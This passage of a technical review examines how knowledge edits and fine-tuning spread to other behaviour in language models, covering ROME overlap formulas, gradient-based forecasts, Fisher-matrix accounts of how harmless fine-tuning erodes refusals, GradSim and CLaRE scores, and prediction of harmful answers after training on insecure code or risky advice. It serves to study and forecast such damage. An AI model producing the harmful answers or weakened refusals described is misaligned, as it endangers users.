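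The exceptions are odd pairs, such as the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky and the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, their overlap is 0.98 if the edit targets Mayakovsky and 0.87 if it targets Bukovsky. In GPT-J it is 1.00 in both directions, as it is for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu, Cao and colleagues conclude that the facts about such pairs are closely related, and that an edit making Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would also make Bukovsky one.

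Spelling seems a better explanation. In GPT-J, every pair with an overlap of 1.00 ends in the same word or the same few characters, and the next-highest overlap is only 0.13. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first layer's MLP receives only the current token. Two names that end in the same token must therefore have the same key there, whatever they refer to. By the middle layers, where ROME normally edits, attention has added information from the rest of the name. The formula is correct for the first layer, where an edit would treat both names alike, but a high overlap need not reflect anything the model has learned about the two subjects.

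For a series of edits, the off-target changes add up:

total change for k = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) δᵢ

Here pᵢ(k) is the overlap of k with the key of edit i, and δᵢ is the change that edit i makes for its own key. Hu, Cao and colleagues write that the total grows in proportion to the number of edits. But the overlaps they measured average about zero, so positive and negative terms partly cancel, which suggests slower growth. If the signs were random, the interference from 10,000 edits would be about 100 times that of one edit, rather than 10,000 times, but it could still be enough to ruin a model.

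They also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them, as accumulating interference would cause. But they did not compare each fact's total overlap with how soon the model forgot it, which would have tested whether the formula predicts forgetting.

### One step of gradient training

The effect of a small fine-tuning step on another example depends on the gradients of both examples. Let L be the loss on the training example, which is lower when the desired response is more probable, and let L′ be the loss on another example. A step of size η changes the weights by −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient. To first order, meaning that terms in η² and beyond are left out,

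ΔL′ ≈ −η ∇L · ∇L′

Training on one example also improves the model's performance on the other if the two gradients point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions.

For one linear layer and one token, the product splits into two parts. The layer turns an activation *a* into z = Wa. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. This is the error signal, and moving z against it lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to W is then δaᵀ, and a training step changes the layer's output on another activation a′ by

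ΔW a′ = −η (a·a′) δ

The other example has its own error signal, δ′, so its loss changes by

ΔL′ ≈ −η (a·a′)(δ·δ′)

This is activation overlap times error-signal overlap. As in ROME, the edit adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, but here the multiple is the plain overlap a·a′, without C⁻¹. The right way to compare activations therefore depends on the editing method. Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the product of the two overlaps is only approximate even for a very small step.

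Activation overlap can't give the sign of the effect. Suppose that the layer produces scores for two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and that the model gives each a probability of 0.5 on two questions. The activations for the questions have an overlap of 0.8. Training teaches the model to answer "yes" to one of them, so δ = (0.5 − 1, 0.5 − 0) = (−0.5, 0.5). The right answer to the other question is "no", so δ′ = (0.5, −0.5). Then

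(a·a′)(δ·δ′) = 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4

With η = 0.1, the loss on the other question rises by 0.04, and the probability of its right answer falls from 50% to 48%. If its right answer had been "yes", the activations would have been the same, but the product would have been +0.4 and the probability of the right answer would have risen. Qin and colleagues predict ripple effects by comparing gradients, while Baser and colleagues use activations alone, so this difference matters when comparing their results on real facts.

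Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the same idea to whole language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, restates their formula for training on prompt x with response y:

Δ log π(· | x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y) + O(η²)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of every possible next token on another prompt, x′. G is the error signal at the output. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is built from the gradients of the scores on both prompts with respect to every trainable weight, so it accounts for attention and every other layer to first order. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. This is needed because the probabilities must still add up to 1. In the yes-or-no example, K multiplies by 0.8.

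The formula can explain effects that look paradoxical. For example, some training methods show a model a preferred and a rejected response and lower the probability of the rejected one. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), this can make both responses less probable. The thesis also uses a simplified model to derive an influence score for single tokens, which identifies harmful tokens before the weights change.

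The first-order account implies a symmetry, because the product of two examples' gradients is the same whichever example is used for training. If training on A improves B, then an equally small step on B from the same starting point should improve A. Finding pairs that break this rule would be an easy way to show that first-order forecasts had failed.

### How long the first-order account lasts

Gradients change as the weights do, so a forecast from the starting gradients becomes less reliable with each training step. Its ranking of the effects may stay accurate for longer than its estimates of their size. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found the relative influence of one example on others to be roughly stable during fine-tuning. This stability would let a forecaster rank the likely off-target effects before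 training starts.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel often describes fine-tuning well when the task is presented as a natural prompt. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can keep this description accurate by penalizing movement away from the original weights. The penalty could make an edit more predictable, though it might also limit what the model learns.

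Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the first-order account fails where people would most like to rely on it. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can weaken a model's refusals. This is surprising if refusals depend on only a few directions among billions of weights. A random update to a billion weights would put about one ten-millionth of its squared length into any given 100-dimensional subspace, so it should barely affect refusals.

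To measure the damage, Springer and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how much the model's answers to a set of prompts change when the weights move slightly in each direction. If Δθ is the change in all the weights, written as one long vector, the loss of alignment is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of F. The model is highly sensitive to movement along each of them (at least some value λ), and its sensitivity to all other directions adds up to at most a small number ε.
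2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient g starts almost perpendicular to these directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P projects onto the sensitive subspace.
3. Curvature coupling: the gradient turns towards the subspace as the weights move, so ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ. Here (∇g)g is the rate at which g changes along its own direction.

For very small training steps, the weights after training time t have moved by

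θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + O(t³)

where θ* is the starting point. The −tg term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, by the second condition. The next term does, and it grows with t². Because the damage depends on the square of this movement, it should be at least proportional to γ²t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the lower bound by 16. If the gradient had pointed into the subspace from the start, the damage would have grown with t², and doubling the time would have multiplied it by only 4.

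A t⁴ law would make the damage hard to forecast. A developer who tested the model early would find almost none, and a straight line through the first few results would badly underestimate the later damage.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The main proof assumes that the original model is already perfect at every alignment skill, so the damage has no first-order term. An appendix uses a weaker condition that also removes the first-order term. The main proof also treats training as a smooth flow instead of a series of noisy steps, and keeps the sensitive directions fixed. A second appendix allows these directions to rotate, but then the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

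The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage is a constant times t⁴, minus a remainder that may be as large as a constant times t³. For small t, the remainder can be larger than the t⁴ term. If both constants were 1, the bound at t = 0.1 could be as low as 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and so doesn't show that any damage occurs. For large t, the expansion the proof relies on may no longer be accurate. The t⁴ law may still hold in some cases, but the published argument doesn't establish it, and the claim that damage is inevitable is too strong.

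Springer and colleagues tested part of the theory by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominate it, as the first condition requires. For each fine-tuned model, they used a version of the ½ΔθᵀFΔθ formula to compute an overlap score from the final weight difference. They compared this score with the harmfulness of the model's answers to 520 dangerous requests, rated from 1 to 5. They did not check whether damage grew with t⁴, and they did not measure γ, because the second derivatives required too much computation.

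With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data, and the benign datasets scored much lower. A set of 100 ordinary instructions chosen to damage safety raised harmfulness to about 3.7 on both models, but its score did not stand out. The low scores for the benign datasets also do not fit the Qwen results very well, because training on 100 maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.78 for risky financial advice. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Computing the score also requires the finished ΔW, so a developer could use it as a warning before testing but not before training.

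### Changes in sensitivity during fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also use the Fisher matrix. Springer and colleagues attribute the problem to weights drifting into a region where the model was already sensitive, whereas Guo and colleagues report that the sensitivity itself changes during fine-tuning, mostly in the last layers.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training, then fine-tuned them on as few as 100 harmless instructions. For each weight matrix, they calculated the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix and measures sensitivity to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. Safety training had lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's second MLP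 matrix, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. In a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding sharpness for those questions rose by a factor of 1.2.

The two safety-trained versions of Llama answered none of the dangerous requests in the test before the harmless fine-tuning, and 59.6% and 85.7% of them afterwards. Both versions also lost 14 to 16 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general ability as mild, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama.

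If sensitivity can rise elevenfold during training, a forecast that uses the original model's Fisher matrix could be far too low. At least by the end of training, a rise that large is hard to treat as a correction that leaves the main result intact, which is how Springer and colleagues treat such changes.

However, the loss of refusals could have caused the rise in sharpness, rather than the reverse. Guo and colleagues calculate sharpness from the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which grows as the refusal becomes less likely. If a model chooses only between refusing and complying, the gradient with respect to the refusal score is 1 − π, where π is the probability of refusing. A fall in π from 97% to 90% therefore multiplies the squared gradient by about 11. Safety training would lower the measured sharpness by making refusals more likely. This effect doesn't explain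 why the last layer sharpened while the middle layers flattened, so the location of the change may still be informative.

They copied the safety-trained model's activation after the last layer, at the position where the answer begins, into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but it is weak evidence that the difference between the models arises late. That activation almost completely determines the probabilities for the next token, so copying it would remove nearly any difference between two models, wherever it arose. Copying activations from earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is better evidence that the difference arises late.

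Guo and colleagues also tested a first-order explanation, that harmless data damage safety when their gradients resemble those of harmful data. They used two methods to pick the 100 instructions with the least resemblance, and tested each set on three versions of Llama. In five of the six comparisons, the chosen instructions did less damage than random ones. In one of these, the model answered 54.2% of dangerous requests after training on the chosen instructions, compared with 83.0% after training on random ones. First-order overlap helps to predict which data are worse, but even the data with the least measured overlap did severe damage. This fits the idea that later changes in the gradient matter, but doesn't quite prove it, because the lowest-ranked examples can still overlap somewhat with harmful data at the start of training.

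The same data can also have very different effects depending on which weights training can change. On the standard version of Llama-3.1, full fine-tuning on 100 instructions raised the share of dangerous requests answered from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4%. After 5,000 instructions, it was 71.2% with full fine-tuning and 44.8% with LoRA. A gradient forecast has to include only the weights that training will change, and even then, a forecast made at the start could miss damage that appears after thousands of examples.

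### From one matrix to the model's answer

ROME's formula is exact for the edited matrix, but the change's effect on the answer depends on the later layers. For example, an edit might change Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship. The model reads from left to right and computes the key at the last token of his name, so the key is the same whether the sentence continues "is a citizen of" or "speaks". Its overlap with k* is therefore equally high in both cases, and the edit adds the same vector to the residual stream. The formula correctly implies that every fact about DiCaprio is at risk, but it can't explain why one answer changes and another doesn't, because that depends on what later attention layers take from the vector and pass on to the end of the sentence.

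The edited matrix also operates on every token, not just on names. A full calculation would require computing a separate overlap for each token in the prompt, then working out how the resulting changes combine.

Before each layer reads the residual stream, normalization rescales the vector to a roughly standard length, so the size of the effect depends mainly on how far the edit turns the vector. Suppose an edit adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the existing one. If the existing vector also has length 5, its direction turns by 45 degrees. If it has length 50, it turns by about 6 degrees. An edit can therefore change two facts by very different amounts even if they have the same overlap.

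An error signal can partly fill this gap. If δ′ is the gradient of the loss on another answer with respect to the edited matrix's output, a first-order estimate of the change in that loss is

ΔL′ ≈ p × δ′ · (v* − Wk*)

where p is the overlap. The model computes δ′ by working backwards from the answer, so it reflects the attention, normalization and later layers involved. But this is reliable only for small changes, and a fact edit is usually large, because it has to replace an answer that the model is confident about.

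All these calculations concern only the next token, but users see whole replies, and errors build up from one token to the next. If an edit makes each token of a particular 100-token reply 1% less likely, the whole reply becomes 63% less likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* considers only the first token for this reason.

Predicting the first few words of a reply may be enough to predict whether a model will refuse a request. Guo and colleagues took a model that answered 59.6% of dangerous requests after harmless fine-tuning and made its replies begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This reduced the share to 2.1% without changing the weights. In a model that had answered 85.7%, the share fell only to 34.9%, so a prediction based on the opening words would still have been wrong about many of its replies.

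## Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

A developer who plans to edit one fact can't check every other fact in the model, so a list of the facts most at risk would be useful. The GradSim and CLaRE scores can produce such a list from the original model alone. Both estimate how strongly an edit to one fact will affect another, GradSim by comparing gradients and CLaRE by comparing activations. Because they are computed before the edit exists, these scores aren't signatures of it and can't contain information about the effects they are supposed to predict.

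### Comparing gradients

Qin and colleagues define GradSim for two facts, x and y, as

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is a prompt (such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of"), a is the model's original answer, and the gradient is with respect to the model's weights. A high score means similar small weight changes would make both answers more likely. The score resembles the first-order formula for a training step, except that cosine similarity omits the gradients' lengths, which affect the size of the change.

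Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, using facts from RippleEdits, and measured how well the related answers updated in three ways. The first measure was the share of 50 sampled replies that contained the correct new answer. The other two were the gain in that answer's log-probability and that gain divided by the gain for the edited fact. The highest correlation between GradSim and these measures was 0.85. However, the points form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits. If GradSim is higher in one cluster, the overall correlation could be high even if GradSim doesn't correlate with how well facts update within either cluster.

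The 0.85 also applies only to questions whose answers should change. For the two kinds of question whose answers should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to wanted ripple effects. But it is a serious weakness for a developer trying to avoid damage, because any substantial drop on these questions is damage. The correlation is possibly missing because the formula uses the edited fact's original answer ("United States"), while the edit promotes a new one ("Syria"), and the weight changes that make each answer more likely may differ.

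Qin and colleagues also used GradSim to examine three common failures, two of which appeared earlier in the DiCaprio example. The abstract says that all of them often go with very low scores, but the results are more varied:

- **Negation.** The original and negated prompts had very high GradSim, and their probabilities rose almost in step.
- **Repeating the new answer.** On the question about DiCaprio's language, GradSim was much higher for "Syria" than for the correct answer, "Arabic".
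- **Other languages.** When they edited Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, in one language and tested it in the other, it did poorly. Here GradSim was close to zero.

Answers that changed along with the edit therefore had higher scores than answers that didn't, regardless of which answers should have changed.

### Comparing activations

CLaRE scores a pair of facts without computing gradients. Baser and colleagues run the original model on each fact's prompt and record the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the layers. The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. They chose the layer based on earlier causal-tracing work, without looking at any ripple effects, and the correlations at that layer were within one percentage point of those at the best layer.

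CLaRE also needs far less storage than GradSim, at about 16 kilobytes per fact compared with about 32 gigabytes for the 8-billion-weight Llama3. Baser and colleagues could therefore score every pair in a corpus of 11,427 facts, or about 65 million pairs.

To test the scores, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. Each pair had one fact to edit and one control fact that the edit did not target. They made the edits with five methods (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE) and took two measurements on the control fact: the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer, and the logit shift. The logit shift is the length of the change in the model's vector of logits, the raw scores for every possible next token before conversion to probabilities. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations over the five methods.

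| Model | Change measured | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability of the answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logit shift | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability of the answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Logit shift | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama3 | Log-probability of the answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama3 | Logit shift | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

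CLaRE does better than GradSim in all 30 comparisons. But the paper reports two sets of results for what it describes as the same pairs, and they disagree. In the layer-by-layer analysis, CLaRE's correlation with Llama3's logit shift is lower, at 0.62–0.71. That is still well above GradSim's, so CLaRE is probably still the better predictor, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The comparison may also be unfair to GradSim. A strongly negative GradSim should mean a large change in the opposite direction, but both measured changes are absolute values. Baser and colleagues don't mention taking the absolute value of GradSim as well. If they didn't, some pairs that are highly connected according to GradSim would have counted as the least connected.

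### Limits of the CLaRE results

A developer needs to know whether the model will become less likely to give the right answer. CLaRE's correlations can't show this, because a doubling and a halving of the answer's probability count as the same change. The logit shift is even less closely related to the model's behaviour. Adding 0.1 to every logit changes no probabilities, but it would produce a logit shift of about 22 with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

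The choice of pairs probably raised the correlations too. Baser and colleagues made a trial run with AlphaEdit and picked pairs that covered a wide range of logit shifts. This is a sensible way to study large effects, which might otherwise be rare. But most pairs in the corpus have a CLaRE score between 0.2 and 0.6, and Baser and colleagues report that effects are negligible below about 0.7. Ranking random pairs would therefore mostly mean ranking tiny changes.

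A score that does well on a balanced sample can also produce many false alarms when an edit disturbs few facts. Suppose a score flags 90% of the facts that an edit disturbs and 10% of the facts that it doesn't. In a sample with 500 of each, 90% of the flagged facts are disturbed. If the edit disturbs only 100 facts out of 10,000, the same score flags 90 disturbed facts and 990 undisturbed ones.

Baser and colleagues acknowledge that a high CLaRE score indicates risk but doesn't guarantee an effect. In one example, an edit to GPT-2 XL changed the capital of Denmark to London, and the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Some other effects they call "minimal" are larger. After an edit to the official language of the Italian Republic, the log-probability of the Dutch Republic's official language changed by 2.12. If the logarithms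 are natural, that is a factor of about eight, enough to reduce an answer's probability from 80% to 10%.

CLaRE also gives the same score whatever the new answer is. Changing Denmark's capital to London might affect a fact about Sweden very differently from changing it to Oslo, but both edits involve the same pair of facts. The score is also the same for every editing method, although Baser and colleagues found that ROME and PRUNE often caused stronger and wider ripple effects than RECT and MEMIT. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the score can't reflect the asymmetry that the overlap formula for ROME implies.

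A more basic uncertainty is whether CLaRE measures anything about a particular pair of facts that a simpler method would miss. The 11,427 facts use only 212 prompt formats, or about 54 facts per format. Many of the prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The official language of Poland is". The model therefore processes the same words before "Poland" as it does before "Germany", which should make the two vectors more alike. Similar wording may well be part of why editing one fact affects another. But if so, a text-similarity baseline might do just as well, and Baser and colleagues do not report one.

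They report no control for easily disturbed facts either. If facts that change after almost any edit also tend to have high CLaRE scores, the correlation would appear even if the choice of edited fact made no difference. The appendix plots one edit against many control facts, which holds the edit constant but doesn't solve this problem. A better test would be to subtract each control fact's average change under all the other edits, then check whether CLaRE still predicts the remaining change.

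High scores concentrate on certain facts. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, and the rest of the top 50 are also facts about celebrities. In GPT-2 XL and Llama3, the top facts are mostly about countries. Baser and colleagues label the connected facts as those the top fact "affects", but they counted high scores, not measured changes.

### Wanted and unwanted changes

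Huang, Liu and colleagues examined the two kinds of ripple effect separately in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). For each edit, they collected neighbouring facts that should change and others that should stay the same, then edited GPT-J with five methods. On average, the edited model gave the correct new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, and it lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

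AlphaEdit lost 71.2%, the most of the five, even though its constraint is designed to protect existing knowledge. This may be because many of the facts meant to be preserved concern the edited subject. Such facts may share the edited fact's key, and no constraint on other keys can protect them.

Huang and colleagues then divided the edits into three equal groups by each of three measurements, all made on the original model.

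| Measurement | How they calculate it | Wanted changes | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-space coupling | Cosine similarity between the keys of the edited fact and its neighbours | Most frequent at moderate values | More frequent at higher values |
| Pre-trained entanglement | Cosine similarity between gradients, in the edited layers only | More frequent at higher values for most methods | Weaker association |
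| Neighbourhood sensitivity | How tightly the keys of the facts to preserve cluster together | No comparable increase | Clearest increase |

Pre-trained entanglement is essentially GradSim restricted to the edited layers. The result agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that similar gradients are associated with wanted changes more than with damage. Similar keys, which are activations, are associated with damage. This may partly explain why CLaRE did better than GradSim on Baser and colleagues' control facts, which were not supposed to change.

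Key-space coupling is harder to interpret for wanted changes. A neighbour whose key is close to the edited one receives much of the same change in the matrix's output. This helps if both facts need similar new values but interferes if they need different ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that this interference is why the success rate falls again at the highest levels of coupling.

Neighbourhood sensitivity is the most revealing of the three because its calculation uses only the facts that should stay the same, not the edited fact's key. The clearest sign of damage in this study is therefore a property of the facts at risk rather than of their relationship to the edit. This makes it more concerning that the CLaRE study didn't control for easily disturbed facts.

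The study compares groups and gives no correlation coefficients for these patterns. Huang and colleagues call the patterns correlational because they did not randomly assign facts to dense or sparse neighbourhoods. A dense neighbourhood might, for instance, belong to a popular subject about which the model stores many facts, and edits to popular subjects tend to work poorly for other reasons too.

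They then built an editing method that uses the pattern. It penalizes large changes to the matrix's output, and the penalty is heavier when the edited key is close to the key of a fact that should be preserved. On Llama3, removing this penalty lowered the relation specificity score from 72.4 to 56.1, while the scores for wanted changes fell by less than two points. This doesn't establish that key-space coupling causes the damage, because the comparison removed the whole penalty on the size of the change, not just the part that depends on nearby keys. Smaller edits would probably have done less damage even without that part.

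### Where a fact is and where to edit it

CLaRE and ROME both rely on causal tracing to choose a layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues reported that causal tracing could locate the layer where a model recalls a fact without predicting which layer was best to edit.

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, tested the same assumption in a model whose training data they controlled completely. They trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million weights on invented facts about 120,000 subjects, each with six attributes. They ran the model on one fact, replaced some of its activations with those from another, and measured how far the answer moved towards the second fact. At the subject's tokens, replacing the first MLP layer's activations moved the answer most.

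This was also the best layer for ROME, so tracing correctly predicted where ROME would work. It was less accurate for fine-tuning. Training only the MLP or only the attention part of any one layer was enough to change a single fact. For ten facts at once, training the last layer was among the best ways to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge, even though replacing attention activations had restored the answer only in the first layer. One possible explanation for both results is that ROME has to change what the model retrieves about the subject, whereas fine-tuning can also change the answer just before the model gives it. The experiment used a very small model and artificial sentences, so the best layers could differ in a large language model.

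Their work also shows that the choice of layers matters for side effects. In another set of invented facts, one attribute always determined a second. ROME always succeeded in changing the first attribute, but the second changed to match in only about 90% of cases. Iofinova and Alistarh also used LoRA to make the model forget the first attribute for every subject. Depending on which layers they trained, the model either mostly forgot the second attribute as well or kept it almost entirely. GradSim and CLaRE scores would be the same in both cases, because the original model and the pair of facts are the same. To predict the difference, a forecaster would need to know at least which layers the edit will change, and probably ΔW itself.

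### When later training removes an edit

Even an accurate forecast applies only to the model right after the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary question-answering tasks. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 gave the new answer in 93.2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced this to 50.5%. But the effect varied widely. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate only from 99.1% to 98.7%. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the rate from 77.9% to 81.2%, perhaps because it removed some edits that had been interfering with others.

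Cheng and colleagues compared how editing and fine-tuning changed activations on 80 prompts, half of them about edited facts. The edits caused small changes, mostly from the edited layers onwards. Fine-tuning caused much larger changes throughout the model, in directions nearly perpendicular to those of the edits. A model that was edited and then fine-tuned had activations much like those of a model that was only fine-tuned. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrites the edits' small changes.

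Tests of the models' answers show that many edits disappear, but the activations are weaker evidence of how. If an edit moves an activation by 1 and fine-tuning moves it by 10 at right angles, the edit's contribution remains in full, because perpendicular changes do not cancel. Yet the total change would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the fine-tuning change and only 0.1 to the edit's. The pattern that Cheng and colleagues found could therefore appear even if every edit survived. Normalization might make the edit's share of the vector too small to matter, or fine-tuning might change how later layers use it, but these possibilities need separate tests.

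After 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 96% of cases. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed, and the figure fell to 72%. The edit's ΔW was unchanged, but it no longer had the same effect. A forecast based on ΔW therefore has to be redone when other weights change.

The size of the activation difference might help predict which edits will last. Cheng and colleagues found that edits that survived fine-tuning had caused larger activation changes than edits that didn't. But they compared only 20 prompts of each kind and sorted them after seeing which edits survived, so the pattern still needs to be tested on new edits.

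### Ranking facts and predicting answers

The evidence supports using CLaRE to decide which facts to test first. Even with many false alarms, a developer who can test only 500 facts will probably find more damage by testing the 500 with the highest scores than by testing 500 chosen at random. An editing method could also use the scores to choose which facts to protect, although Baser and colleagues have not tested this. It is still unknown whether choosing facts by CLaRE score would find more damage than choosing similarly worded facts or facts that most edits disturb.

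Predicting the edited model's new answer is a different problem, because the answer depends on the original probabilities as well as on how much the edit changes them. Suppose the original model gives "English" a probability of 60% as DiCaprio's language and "Syria" 0.1%. "Syria" will overtake "English" only if the edit changes the ratio between them by a factor of more than 600. Even a change by a factor of 100, which would be a very large ripple effect, would leave "English" as the answer.

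Qin and colleagues' comparison of "Syria" with "Arabic" comes closest to a method for this, because it scores possible new answers as well as the original one. A forecaster could do the same for every plausible answer, estimate how much the edit would change each answer's log-probability, and add that change to the original value. The estimates would have to account for gradient lengths, which GradSim leaves out, and they might be poor for an edit as large as a change of citizenship. Qin and colleagues used the comparison to explain an error they had already seen, so its accuracy on new edits is untested.

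## Predicting how narrow fine-tuning will spread from activations

After editing a fact, researchers can at least check a list of related facts, but fine-tuning on bad financial advice could change almost any answer, including answers about boredom or marriage. Some researchers try to predict which questions the fine-tuned model will answer harmfully, and others which datasets will strengthen a trait such as malice or flattery. Most of the evidence is correlational, and its value depends on what information the forecaster had and when they had it.

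### Which questions will draw harmful answers

One edit can affect similar prompts very differently. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code, the average harmlessness score for "I feel bored" fell from 100 to 83, but the score for a version of the prompt that used JSON stayed at almost exactly 100. The score for a question about making a quick buck fell from 97 to 80, while the score for one about a dinner party fell by only a point.

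They looked for an explanation in activations recorded before the fine-tuning. They ran the original model on each prompt, without an answer, and took the activation *a* after the last layer, either at the last token or averaged over the prompt. They then summarized it by its squared projections onto 150 random directions:

x_j = (a · d_j)²

A Lasso regression predicted each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning from these 150 numbers. Lasso chooses the coefficients b_j that minimize

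squared prediction error + λ Σ|b_j|

The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. It pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, which reduces overfitting.

The test used 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark and 1,414 everyday requests that chatbots had written for the study. Each score was an average over 50 or 100 answers. In cross-validation, Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to some of the questions and predicted the scores of the rest. They used activations from the original model and from the pre-trained model, the earlier version without instruction or safety training. The table gives R² for the last token, then for the average over the prompt.

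| Training data | Test questions | Original model | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 everyday requests | 0.39, 0.44 | 0.41, 0.44 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 harmfulness questions | 0.49, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.48 |
| Insecure code | 320 harmfulness questions | 0.38, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.27 |

These results are respectable, but the errors are still large. On everyday requests, the predictions were typically off by about 20 points out of 100, compared with 26.5 for always predicting the average.

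To test whether the result was due to chance, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores among the questions and refitted the regression, repeating this 200 times. The shuffled R² values were about zero or slightly below, and the real R² was higher than all of them. This gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005, the smallest value possible with 200 shuffles. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the regression may be relying on each question's topic. Questions about weapons or drugs might get lower scores after almost any harmful training, and the activations surely reflect what a question is about. A regression on ordinary text embeddings would show how much of the R² comes from topic, but the study doesn't include one.

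The table gives some reason to suspect that the original model determines much of the pattern of scores. The pre-trained model's activations predicted the scores about as well as the original model's, so the regression doesn't seem to depend on anything that safety training added. The activations contain no information about the edit, which enters only through the fitted coefficients. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original model can't determine everything, because then every training dataset would produce nearly the same pattern of scores, and the patterns differ.

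### Shifts shared by training and test prompts

Their second result concerns activation differences, so it requires the finished model. Let *x* be the activation difference on an evaluation prompt and μ the average difference on the training prompts. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, along which the training differences vary most. The rebuilt difference is

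x̂ = μ + Σⱼ ((x − μ) · vⱼ) vⱼ

with the sum over the first *k* directions. The similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 mentioned earlier is the cosine between x̂ and x at the last token with k = 128. A random 128-dimensional subspace would give much less. Activations in this model have 5,120 entries, so projecting an arbitrary vector onto such a subspace would give a cosine of about √(128/5120), or 0.16.

The overlap is therefore real, but it may not be specific to misalignment. Fine-tuning on recipes might also shift the activations on training and evaluation prompts in common directions, because it changes how the model begins any answer. Repeating the measurement on a model fine-tuned on harmless data would test this. Zhang and colleagues leave benign prompts to future work.

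Part of this analysis uses only information available before training. It measures how much of each evaluation prompt's original activation lies in the subspace that the training prompts' original activations mainly occupy. Prompts with a larger share in that subspace had activation differences that were easier to rebuild after training. With 128 directions and the last token, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation at layer 32 and 26% at layer 64, compared with 3% and 4% for random directions. Averaging over the prompt's tokens weakened the relationship at both layers.

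A developer could use the share to rank prompts by how closely their activations will follow those of the training prompts. But the study relates the share only to activations, and a prompt's activation can follow those of the training prompts without the answer becoming harmful. Random directions are also a weak control. Activations on ordinary English prompts have a lot in common, so the main directions of an unrelated set of prompts would probably do better than random ones too.

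### Projecting training data onto a trait

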